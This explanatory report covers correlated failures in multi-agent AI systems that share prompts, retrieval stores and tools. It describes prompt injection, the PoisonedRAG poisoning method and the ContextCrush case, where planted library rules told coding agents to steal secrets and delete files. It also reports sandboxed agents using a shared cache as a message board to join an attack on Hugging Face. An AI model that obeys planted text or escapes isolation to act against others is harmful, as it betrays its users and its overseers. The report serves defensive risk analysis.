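# Shared-context failures in multi-agent AI systems through poisoned retrieval sources, common system prompts and misconfigured tools

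## What agents share and how one faulty input reaches all of them

A shared-context failure is an error that several AI agents make because they all read the same faulty input. The input can be a retrieved document, a line in a system prompt or the output of a tool. Many organisations give all their agents the same documents, prompts and tools, so one fault can produce the same wrong result across the whole group. Because the agents then agree with each other, the error is easy to mistake for a correct answer.

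An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can call tools. A tool is a program or service that the agent can use, together with its description, permissions and settings. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the model and the ordinary software around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a text, and the model produces more text, which may be an answer or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the text and gives the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The growing text is the agent's context. The model's output depends only on this context, its training and some randomness in how it picks words.

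### Twenty invoice agents

Suppose a company uses twenty agents to check supplier invoices. Three of them review each invoice separately, and the company pays if all three approve it.

When an invoice arrives, the software starts each reviewer's context with the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every task. One of its rules is to hold any invoice that has no matching purchase order. All twenty agents share this text, so it is called a base system prompt. The software adds the invoice next, then searches the company's policy store, which holds documents on suppliers, approval limits and bank details, and copies the best-matching passages into the context. A store that software searches this way is called a retrieval source. If the invoice is in a foreign currency, the agent calls a conversion tool, and the software adds the result to the context. The model then writes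 "approve" or "hold".

The company has good reasons to keep one policy store, one base system prompt and one conversion tool. Twenty private copies of the payment policy would drift apart, and a supplier's treatment would depend on which agents happened to get the invoice. One copy also costs less to maintain. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of model, noting that an organisation that makes its agents different takes on extra work and gives up easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour. When a rule changes, a clerk edits a single page and every agent can apply the new rule to the next invoice, but a mistaken edit reaches every agent too.

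### How a passage becomes an instruction

The model cannot reliably treat a policy page as material to consult and the system prompt as orders to follow. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that system instructions, user requests, retrieved text and tool results all reach the model as one continuous stream of tokens, the small pieces in which it processes text. Markers in the stream label each stretch with a role such as system, user or tool, and the label is supposed to determine how much authority the text has.

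To test whether role labels work, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. They then tried text that sounded like a user's request but was labelled as tool output. If the label alone had determined the role, the classifier would have scored this text at 100% for tool output, but the scores ranged from 9% to 20% across the models they tested. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the roles were least confused to 70% where they were most confused.

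Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places commands in material that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Database engines handle commands and data differently, so programmers could prevent SQL injection by writing queries in which nothing a visitor types can run as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, without separating commands from data. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden line asking for approval, a model that scores CVs may act on it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

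Telephone companies once had a version of the same problem, described in Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Control signals travelled on the same channel as voices, so callers could imitate them by whistling into the phone until a new system in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel. Developers of language models have found no equivalent so far. Putting delimiters, role labels and warnings around retrieved text helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these are not a hard security boundary.

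Training has nevertheless made the best models difficult to hijack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, on a benchmark of 1,804 injection attacks, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other developers' models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat but on 3.77% of those in content that its agents processed. Shared documents and tool results reach agents by this second route. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a training method that kept the success rate of ready-made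 attacks below 0.5% on two small models, but attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times still broke into up to 10% of forty known weak spots.

All these figures measure resistance to planted commands, not to false statements. If a policy page gives the wrong approval limit, it contains no command to resist, and an agent that applies the limit is doing its job. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered user-written web pages without injecting any instructions, and research agents then returned and cited the altered content. Placing false or malicious content where agents will later read it as trusted material is called poisoning.

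### Three faults in the invoice system

An outsider who can upload supplier documents adds a page to the policy store. The page allows long-standing suppliers to change their bank details by email, without a confirming phone call. A forged email then changes a supplier's bank details to a thief's. Each of the three reviewers searches the store, retrieves the page and approves a payment to the thief's account.

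An employee changes the base system prompt to require purchase orders only for invoices above 5,000 euros. All twenty agents then approve smaller invoices without a purchase order, and the employee's friend submits a series of bills for 4,900 euros.

A technician updating a setting accidentally makes the conversion tool multiply by the exchange rate instead of dividing by it. At 1.20 dollars to the euro, an invoice for 12,000 dollars should convert to 10,000 euros, but the tool returns 14,400. The reviewers compare this with the purchase order, which is also in dollars and goes through the same tool. The two figures match, and the company overpays by 4,400 euros.

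The agents would have acted the same way if the policy page had been a careless draft, the prompt edit a typing error, or the currency setting an act of sabotage. Engineers use the term "common cause" for an event, accidental or deliberate, that makes several supposedly independent components fail. In one real case, a prompt instruction seems to have caused a failure without any attacker. xAI's chatbot Grok was told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Reid and colleagues report that it appeared to treat this permission as an order to be politically incorrect.

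Intent and position matter for defence. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes adversaries who control outside content, act as authorised users, control a participating agent, or control infrastructure such as a common data store. An adversary's position largely determines which inputs they can change, and so which safeguards would help, but it does not affect what the agents do once the faulty text is in their contexts.

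### Messages, models and shared inputs

The three reviewers never communicated with one another, and the failures did not require it. In a starker case from Anthropic, an attacker sends one email with a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes, whose owners may be strangers to each other. Anthropic says the email "compromises every agent that summarizes it".

Anthropic's own success rates show that a shared faulty input does not make every agent fail. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) splits an attack through a document collection into two stages: the search must retrieve the malicious text, and the agent must then act on it. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini worked from the same poisoned collection, their results differed sharply. A shared input exposes every agent that reads it to the same fault, but how many fail depends on the search, the wording and the model. A poisoned page affects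 only agents whose searches return it, whereas an edit to the base system prompt is in every agent's context from the start.

An error can also travel from one agent to the next in messages. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The procurement agent orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Only the forecasting agent looked at the chart. Hostile text can spread the same way, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) traces how one compromised message is forwarded repeatedly until it causes a cascade. In such cases, cutting the connections between agents early would confine the damage to one agent.

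Agents that run on the same model can also share errors without exchanging messages or receiving a faulty input. If the model tends to misread a certain date format, all three invoice reviewers will misread it, even though each has a clean copy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines this effect in small models making rough numerical estimates. On one of its data sets, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. For answers from different models the correlation was still 0.59, so mixing models weakens the common error without removing it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models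 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. One remedy the paper recommends is grounding, which means supplying reliable source text. This is sensible, but an organisation that grounds all its agents in the same collection of texts replaces some of its exposure to the model's errors with exposure to errors in that collection.

In practice, shared evidence and overlapping training data can both contribute to correlated errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three agents, each on a different model, that judged how real events had turned out. Their errors correlated at between 0.53 and 0.69. The paper attributes this mostly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading retrieved evidence, but also suggests overlapping training data as a possible cause in the most correlated pair, DeepSeek and Llama. The correlation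 alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

A little algebra from *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows why the two need different remedies. Suppose many agents estimate some quantity from a single source. Let σ² be the variance of the source's own error, ν² the variance of the error that each agent adds when it extracts the figure, and γ the correlation between the extraction errors of any two agents, which a common model can raise. However many agents the organisation adds, the information in their combined estimate cannot exceed

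$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2}$$

If σ² and ν² are both 1 and γ is 0.5, one agent supplies 0.5 units of information and a million agents together supply at most 0.67. Using more varied models can reduce γ but not σ². Only a better source or a second, independent one can reduce σ².

The practical difference between the failures shows in what makes each of them go away:

| Change to the system | Shared-context failure | Error spread by messages | Error from a shared model |
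|---|---|---|---|
| Stop messages between agents | Remains | Stays with the first agent | Remains |
| Correct the shared input | Stops for new tasks | Remains if the first agent's own slip caused it | Remains |
| Move the agents to different models | Often remains, though some models may resist | May remain | Shrinks, seldom to nothing |

Shared memory acts as both a message and a shared input, because one agent writes a note to a store as it would write a message, and every other agent then reads it as an input. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists the poisoning of such stores among the attacks that have few established countermeasures.

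### Inherited and amplified effects

Yang and colleagues offer a more general test of what a group of agents contributes to a failure, which is to remove the interaction between the agents and see whether the effect changes. They call the effect inherited if it stays largely the same, and amplified if it was possible anyway but interaction made it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. They use separate labels for effects that arise only when agents or steps combine and for effects, such as collusion, that have no meaning for a single agent.

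By this test, the currency fault is inherited, because the company would still overpay by 4,400 euros with only one reviewer. The other two reviewers failed to catch the error but did not make it worse. But suppose one reviewer had saved a note in shared memory giving 14,400 euros as the usual amount for this supplier. Other reviewers would keep reading the note and approving the inflated sum even after the technician repaired the tool. Interaction between the reviewers would then have prolonged the fault, so the overpayments after the repair would count as amplified damage.

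Researchers often don't separate inherited effects from amplified ones. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects, and only six of them ran the same attack on a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works against a group, but not whether a single agent would have failed just as badly. A test on a single agent can expose an inherited fault, which is convenient for anyone securing a deployment. But such a test doesn't measure the fault's reach, meaning the number of agents, tasks and actions it can affect, because that depends on which other agents read the same input.

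## Mapping the shared inputs and calculating how many agents fail together

To work out how many agents each shared input can affect, an organisation first has to list, for every agent, the prompts in its context, the stores it searches, the tools it calls, the credentials it logs in with, the memory it reads and writes, and the safety filters that screen its inputs or outputs. Credentials and filters belong on the list because they can also fail for many agents at once. If ten agents use the same account, one stolen password exposes the work of all ten. A filter that misses an attack on one agent may also miss it on every other agent it screens.

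Each entry should also record who can change the input and which other agents use it. People without editing rights can also change an input. In the invoice company, a supplier can add a page to the policy store through an upload form, and so can anyone who edits a folder that the store copies every night. The outside firm that supplies exchange rates can change what the conversion tool returns. Tracing each input to its origin helps identify who can change it. It also helps identify shared inputs, because two stores with different names count as one input if both copy the same master document.

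The procedure for auditing agents in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) begins with an inventory like this one. An outsider can check the inventory against the company's login system, its store of access keys and the settings of the gateway that carries the agents' calls. Ghanem and Al-Bander also record the configuration that is actually running, because a package can silently load a reduced set of rules, so that its name and version no longer describe what is running. They don't accept a component as independent if its supplier won't disclose what it is built on.

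### The reach table

Suppose the invoice company's twenty agents handle 500 invoices a day. Agents 1 to 14 review the 400 domestic invoices and agents 15 to 20 review the 100 in foreign currencies. Turning the list around, with one row for each input, gives this table:

| Shared input | Who can change it | Agents 1–14 (domestic) | Agents 15–20 (foreign) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base system prompt | Two administrators | Always read it | Always read it | 20 agents, 500 invoices a day |
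| Policy store | Finance clerks, and suppliers through the upload form | Read what their searches return | Read what their searches return | Up to 20 agents and 500 invoices a day |
| Conversion tool | One technician, and the exchange-rate firm | Don't use it | Use it | 6 agents, 100 invoices a day |
| Memory of supplier notes | Agents 1–14, and anyone whose text they summarise | Read and write it | Don't use it | 14 agents, 400 invoices a day |
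| Filter against planted commands | The firm that supplies it | Use it | Use it | 20 agents, 500 invoices a day |

Each row lists the agents and tasks that a fault can affect. The agents' permissions determine what actions the fault can lead to, so a wrong exchange rate does more damage if the agents can release payments than if they only advise a clerk. A fault also affects more tasks the longer it lasts. If nobody notices the wrong rate for five days, it affects 500 invoices.

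The figures for the policy store are upper limits, because searches return some pages far more often than others. A page on one supplier's bank details might come up twice a month, while the page on approval limits might come up in nearly every review. The most frequently retrieved pages, which can be found in the search logs, deserve rows of their own. Another reason to give the store attention first is that it reaches many agents and has writers from outside the company.

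The columns show which inputs a group of agents shares. Agents 15, 16 and 17 share the prompt, the policy store, the conversion tool and the filter, so if all three review the same invoice, a fault in any of these inputs can mislead them all.

### Sharing that nobody declared

Some shared inputs will be missing from the first draft of the table because nobody decided to share them. Some of these come from frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build groups of agents. *AutoGen* (2023) describes a group chat in which all the agents share one context and a manager program broadcasts each message to the whole group. The comparison system in *Situating AI Agents in their World* (2025) used a later version of the same framework with its default settings, and its agents also broadcast to all other members. If one agent quotes a poisoned page, the text enters every member's context,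 even if that member has no access to the store. The group's message history therefore needs its own row in the table.

Memory can be a shared input too. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) traces how content would spread through memory in LangChain and CrewAI. In LangChain, an entry such as "always recommend Product X" stays in a conversation buffer, and later runs that read the buffer inherit it. In CrewAI, malicious content from one agent's tool can enter a shared memory and change what another agent does. Both examples come from analysis of how the frameworks work, not from reported incidents.

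In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a place to save notes. All four used the same store, but they had no reason to think it was shared, because their prompts described it as attached to the workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents held different halves of a calculation, so neither could finish without a number that the other had worked out. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when another researcher rebuilt the experiment separately. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 0 of 50 in both versions.

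GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when the prompt included the ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without it. Other models rarely saved anything for their partners to find, and Gemini 3.7 Flash saved no intermediate result in 100 runs. Yet when Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, with no author's name, Gemini's agents found and used them in all 50 runs of both versions. Those numbers were correct, but a false one would have reached the agents the same way.

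Agents can also read each other's stored values by accident. In one version of the experiment, agents running GPT-5 nano read values written by other agents 76 times. In 61 of those cases, the agent had earlier saved its own value under the same name, and another agent had since overwritten it. Names such as "calc" and "temp" accounted for 48 of the 76 reads. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating the agents' stores, giving each agent its own set of names and logging every access.

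The problem has already occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments found that they shared a cache of software packages and began using it as a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 agents on the board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

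Networks can also connect agents in unplanned ways. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. One ran each agent in its own Docker container, an isolated space for running software, but Docker's default settings put the containers on a common network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used another container to read three random markers from it. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. A second set-up gave each session its own network, which blocked the transfer from the start. In a third, agents had separate browsers but used shared accounts to log in to the same web applications, so one agent could in principle leave text there for another.

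Declared access limits can also fail. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that identified the agent making a request but didn't use that identity to restrict access, so agents could read entries they had no right to see. Agents can also lack information they should have. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 36 issues in which agents saw inconsistent versions of a state they were meant to share, and 42 in which shared or saved information went missing. It finds a clear gap between how developers design agents' memory and how that memory behaves when it runs.

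A table drawn from design documents is therefore only a first draft. Wu and colleagues' method can also test it. The tester saves a random marker through one agent, then tries to read it through each of the others. If another agent returns the marker, the two share something, even if the documents don't show it. This confirms that a path exists but doesn't show that agents will use it.

### A shared cause puts a floor under the risk

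Once the table shows what an invoice's reviewers share, a simple model can roughly estimate how much protection three reviews still offer. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of the invoices it should hold. If their errors are independent, all three approve the same bad invoice with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125%, or one bad invoice in 8,000. If the company needed only two approvals to pay, the risk would be about 0.73%.

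Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for components whose failures are not independent. It divides each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a common cause that defeats all the components at once, and the rest happen separately. Let p be the failure rate of one reviewer. The common cause then strikes with probability γ = βp. When it doesn't strike, each reviewer fails independently with probability q, chosen so that its total failure rate is still p:

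$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q$$

All k reviewers fail if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't and each of them fails separately:

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ fail}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

If a tenth of each reviewer's failures comes from a shared input, β is 0.1, γ is 0.5% and q is about 4.52%. The probability that all three fail is 0.5% from the shared input plus about 0.009% from separate errors, or roughly 0.51%. That is about one bad invoice in 200, some 40 times the figure for independent reviewers, although each reviewer is as accurate as before. The risk that a majority fails rises much less, to 1.09%, because two separate errors on the same invoice were already fairly common.

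Adding reviewers hardly helps:

| Reviewers | Majority fails, independent | Majority fails, β = 0.1 | All fail, independent | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 0.00003% | 0.50% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.50% | Practically 0 | 0.50% |

Adding reviewers shrinks q^k but leaves γ unchanged, so no number of reviewers who share the faulty input can push the risk below 0.5%. Two fully independent reviewers who each fail 5% of the time would both fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that adding one independent reviewer to the first reduces risk more than adding any number of dependent ones whenever the product of the two independent reviewers' failure rates is below γ. They add that no real reviewer is perfectly independent, so 0.25% is an ideal.

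The model assumes that a common cause makes either every agent fail or none, so it overstates the risk of unanimous failure when some agents ignore a poisoned page. Reviewers may also differ in quality. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to three different language models and defines the shared failure rate as a fraction of the best one's failure rate, since a cause that makes all three fail can't occur more often than the best one fails.

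They also point out that the program combining the votes can fail. If it does so with probability v, and the reviewers' joint failure has probability F, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)F, so v is another lower limit that adding agents can't reduce. In their trial, three models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard codes. Voting removed 36 of the 37 errors that single models made. The remaining error occurred when a server fault lost one model's answer, leaving two that had to agree. Even so, the vote did not clearly beat the best of the three models, which had made no errors. A company deciding whether to use three reviewers instead of one should therefore compare them with its best reviewer, not an average one.

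### How many reviewers a group is worth

Another way to express dependence is to ask how many independent reviewers would carry as much information as the group. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' errors. If each error has variance v, the average of n errors has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

The average of m independent errors would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

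$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.5, twenty agents count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2 here.

The β in the invoice example corresponds to an r of about 0.095, which makes the three reviewers equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. This effective number describes the reliability of an average, so the loss would be small if the company were averaging the reviewers' estimates. But 2.5 independent reviewers would all fail in roughly 0.05% of cases, a tenth of the true risk, so the beta-factor calculation is the right one for estimating the chance that all three are wrong together.

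### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The beta-factor model assumes that reviewers with no shared input fail independently. The best-known test of this assumption comes from ordinary software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. This approach relied on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment that tested whether they do.

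Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. They all worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

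Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, the number would have been about 126. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the common ones appeared at both universities. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. Several forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard. The specification was not at fault, because the researchers had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

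The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the voting method, and his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured a casual programming process on a small problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies, wherever the critics had published failure rates. A NASA-led group had also tested twenty programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and their failures were not independent either.

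They also noted that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the programmers little room to differ. A long base system prompt that specifies every step of a review may well limit agents in the same way.

The reply also gives evidence in favour of voting. A single program failed in 0.0007 of cases on average, while a vote among three failed in 0.00004, about one-seventeenth as often. The programs' individual failure rates imply that, if failures were independent, a vote among three would have failed in only about 0.000001 of cases. The actual rate was more than thirty times higher.

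This matters for agents because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with them again. The 1986 programmers worked separately and shared little beyond a sound specification, whereas agents that share a model, a prompt and a document store are less independent from the start.

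### Estimating the shared fraction

An organisation can estimate r by giving its reviewers test cases with known answers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the formula for two agents with the same failure rate p:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the invoice company prepares 1,000 bad invoices. Two reviewers each miss 50 of them, including 7 that both miss. Then r is (0.007 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or about 0.095. If their errors were independent, the two would have missed only 2 or 3 of the same invoices. With more than two reviewers, the company can calculate r for each pair and take the average, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) does across tasks and agents.

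The cases must differ from one another. In the chemicals trial, Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each of the nine substances ten times to each model. If the two weaker models had erred independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence against a common cause, because one model's failures all came from a single substance and the other's from three different ones. With so few substances, the odds of no overlap by chance were better than even. Ninety runs on ninety substances would have provided much more evidence about joint failure.

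Data on pairs are not enough to calculate the shared fraction β from r. Under the beta-factor model, an r of 0.095 gives a β of 0.1, but other patterns of failure can produce the same r. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two such patterns for reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with r at about 0.44. In one, a common cause makes every reviewer miss a fault 4.6% of the time. In the other, some faults are harder to catch than others, and the joint miss rate has no floor. Both patterns give the same miss rates for one reviewer and for two. With nine reviewers, all of them miss a fault in 4.64% of cases under the common cause, but in only 0.94% if the faults vary in difficulty. The floor calculated from pairs is therefore the highest possible one, and a better estimate requires counting how often three or more reviewers fail together.

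When safety engineers lack test data, they estimate β from a structured checklist. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives expected values of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics of diverse design. For language models, they calculate a β of up to 0.46 from a panel of nine AI judges whose votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes. In the invoice example, the standard's range would put the floor between 0.025% and 0.25%, and 0.46 would put it at 2.3%. The judges were grading text, so 0.46 is not a forecast for agents that check invoices, but it is high enough that a company should have a reason for assuming a β of 0.05 for its agents.

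### Why past data miss rare poisoning

Test results only cover faults that were present during the test. In the chemicals trial, the answer key came from the same official record as the pages that the models read, so an answer that repeated an error in that record would have been marked correct. Similarly, an organisation that tests its agents on a clean policy store learns how often they misread accurate pages together, but not what happens when a page is false.

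Rare faults can also escape a test on live data. Suppose the three invoice reviewers otherwise fail independently, but a poisoned page deceives all of them on one bad invoice in 2,000. A sample of 1,000 bad invoices has about a 61% chance of containing no such case. In that case, the company would measure an r near zero and conclude that all three reviewers fail on one bad invoice in 8,000, when the true figure is one in 1,600. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, makes a similar argument about critical software. When failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently.

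The rate of poisoning is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what an attacker chooses to do. It may be zero for two years until an attacker uploads a poisoned page in the morning and sends forty forged invoices in the afternoon. Averaging over the two years gives a tiny β, which understates how likely the agents are to fail together during the attack.

Test data and the beta-factor model can describe everyday errors, such as a model repeatedly misreading a date format. For a poisoned page, a bad prompt edit or a wrong tool setting, it is safer to take the input's row in the reach table, assume that every agent listed there fails, and work out the consequences. The company can then plant a harmless error in a test copy of the input and count how many agents act on it.

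## Checking a shared retrieval source

Suppliers can add pages to the invoice company's policy store. How the search picks passages determines whether a false page reaches an agent, and any harm then depends on how the model uses those passages.

### How a search picks passages

Before any agent searches the store, software cuts the documents into short passages, for instance of a hundred words each. A program called an encoder converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. When an agent sends a query, the software converts the query into a vector too and scores every passage by how closely it matches. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as

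$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\bigl(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\bigr)$$

Here Q is the query, T_i is a passage, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders for queries and passages, which may be the same program. Sim measures similarity, often with the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The software copies the k passages with the highest scores into the agent's context, and the model uses them to answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

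Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a reviewer's query about changing a supplier's bank details has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The page on bank details has the vector (0.7, 0.7), so it scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.98. The page on approval limits, at (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.78, and the page on travel expenses, at (0.1, −0.5), scores −0.22. If k is 2, the reviewer gets the pages on bank details and approval limits.

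The retrieval score measures only how close a passage is to the query in meaning. It does not take into account whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when, so a supplier's false page on bank details can rank as high as the company's own page.

### What a poisoned passage has to do

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful poisoning. The poisoned passage must rank among the top k for the query (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the wrong answer (the generation condition). A defender who reliably blocks either condition stops the attack.

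In their experiment, the attacker could add texts to a store but couldn't read it, and had no access to the search software or the model. For each of 100 factual questions, the researchers chose a wrong answer and had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it, such as a report that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI. Each passage opened with the question itself to match the query closely. The researchers added the passages to a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia texts. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 then each gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. With a clean store, PaLM 2 had answered 70% correctly.

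The researchers also tested the two halves of the passage separately. Copies of the question, with no false statement, filled the search results but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The false statements without the question made up about half of the results, yet they produced the wrong answer 69% of the time, and every time on a second set of questions, HotpotQA. A false page can therefore meet both conditions without any wording aimed at the search, so an honest mistake can too.

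The 97% figure comes from a setting that favoured the attacker. The search returned only five passages, and about 96% of them were planted. When the search returned 50 passages, about five of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the planted answer to 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the question set. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

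*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that *PoisonedRAG*'s method works only when the planted passages outnumber those that contain the correct answer. Five planted passages among 50 could still succeed 41% of the time, possibly because many of the other 45 did not contain the answer. The 2025 paper describes another method that needs only one planted text per question and can also change the answers to related questions.

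A company's policy store may be more exposed to a false page than Wikipedia is, because Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, while a well-kept policy store gives each rule once. If someone adds a false page on bank details, only one true page contradicts it.

### Why one passage can mislead every agent

Agents that send the same query to the same store get the same passages, because the retrieval scores don't depend on which agent sends the query. If the three invoice reviewers use the same query, they will all find the false page on bank details or all miss it.

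Giving agents different wording, search software or models may not stop a poisoned source from fooling them together. Zou and colleagues varied all three and found little protection, though they tested one agent at a time. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, planted passages still made up 83% of the results, and the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%. The success rate stayed between 95% and 97% with three different search programs, and ranged from 88% to 97% across eight language models.

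PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7B each gave the planted answer to 97 of 100 questions. If they faced the same questions, all three gave the same wrong answer to at least 91 of them, even if each model's three exceptions were different questions. A panel of reviewers built on these models from Google, OpenAI and Meta would have agreed on the wrong answer to those questions.

In a test of 1,000 questions that the attack had not targeted, planted passages turned up for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. A company that spot-checks its agents with random questions could easily conclude that the store is clean.

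### Who may add pages

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* could succeed without knowing the system, just by adding text to the retrieval source, so the first thing to check is who can add text there.

Context7 is an open store that supplies coding agents with current documentation for software libraries. The software company Upstash runs it, and agents such as Claude Code and Cursor reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports more than 8 million downloads. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and add "Custom Rules", extra instructions to help agents use its documentation. Context7 passed these rules unchanged to every agent that asked about the library.

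Researchers at the security company Noma found the flaw and named it ContextCrush. In their demonstration, the rules for a poisoned library contained instructions for the agent to collect secrets from the developer's configuration files, send them to an outside address and then delete local files as a "cleanup". The agent had the developer's permissions and received the commands alongside genuine documentation.

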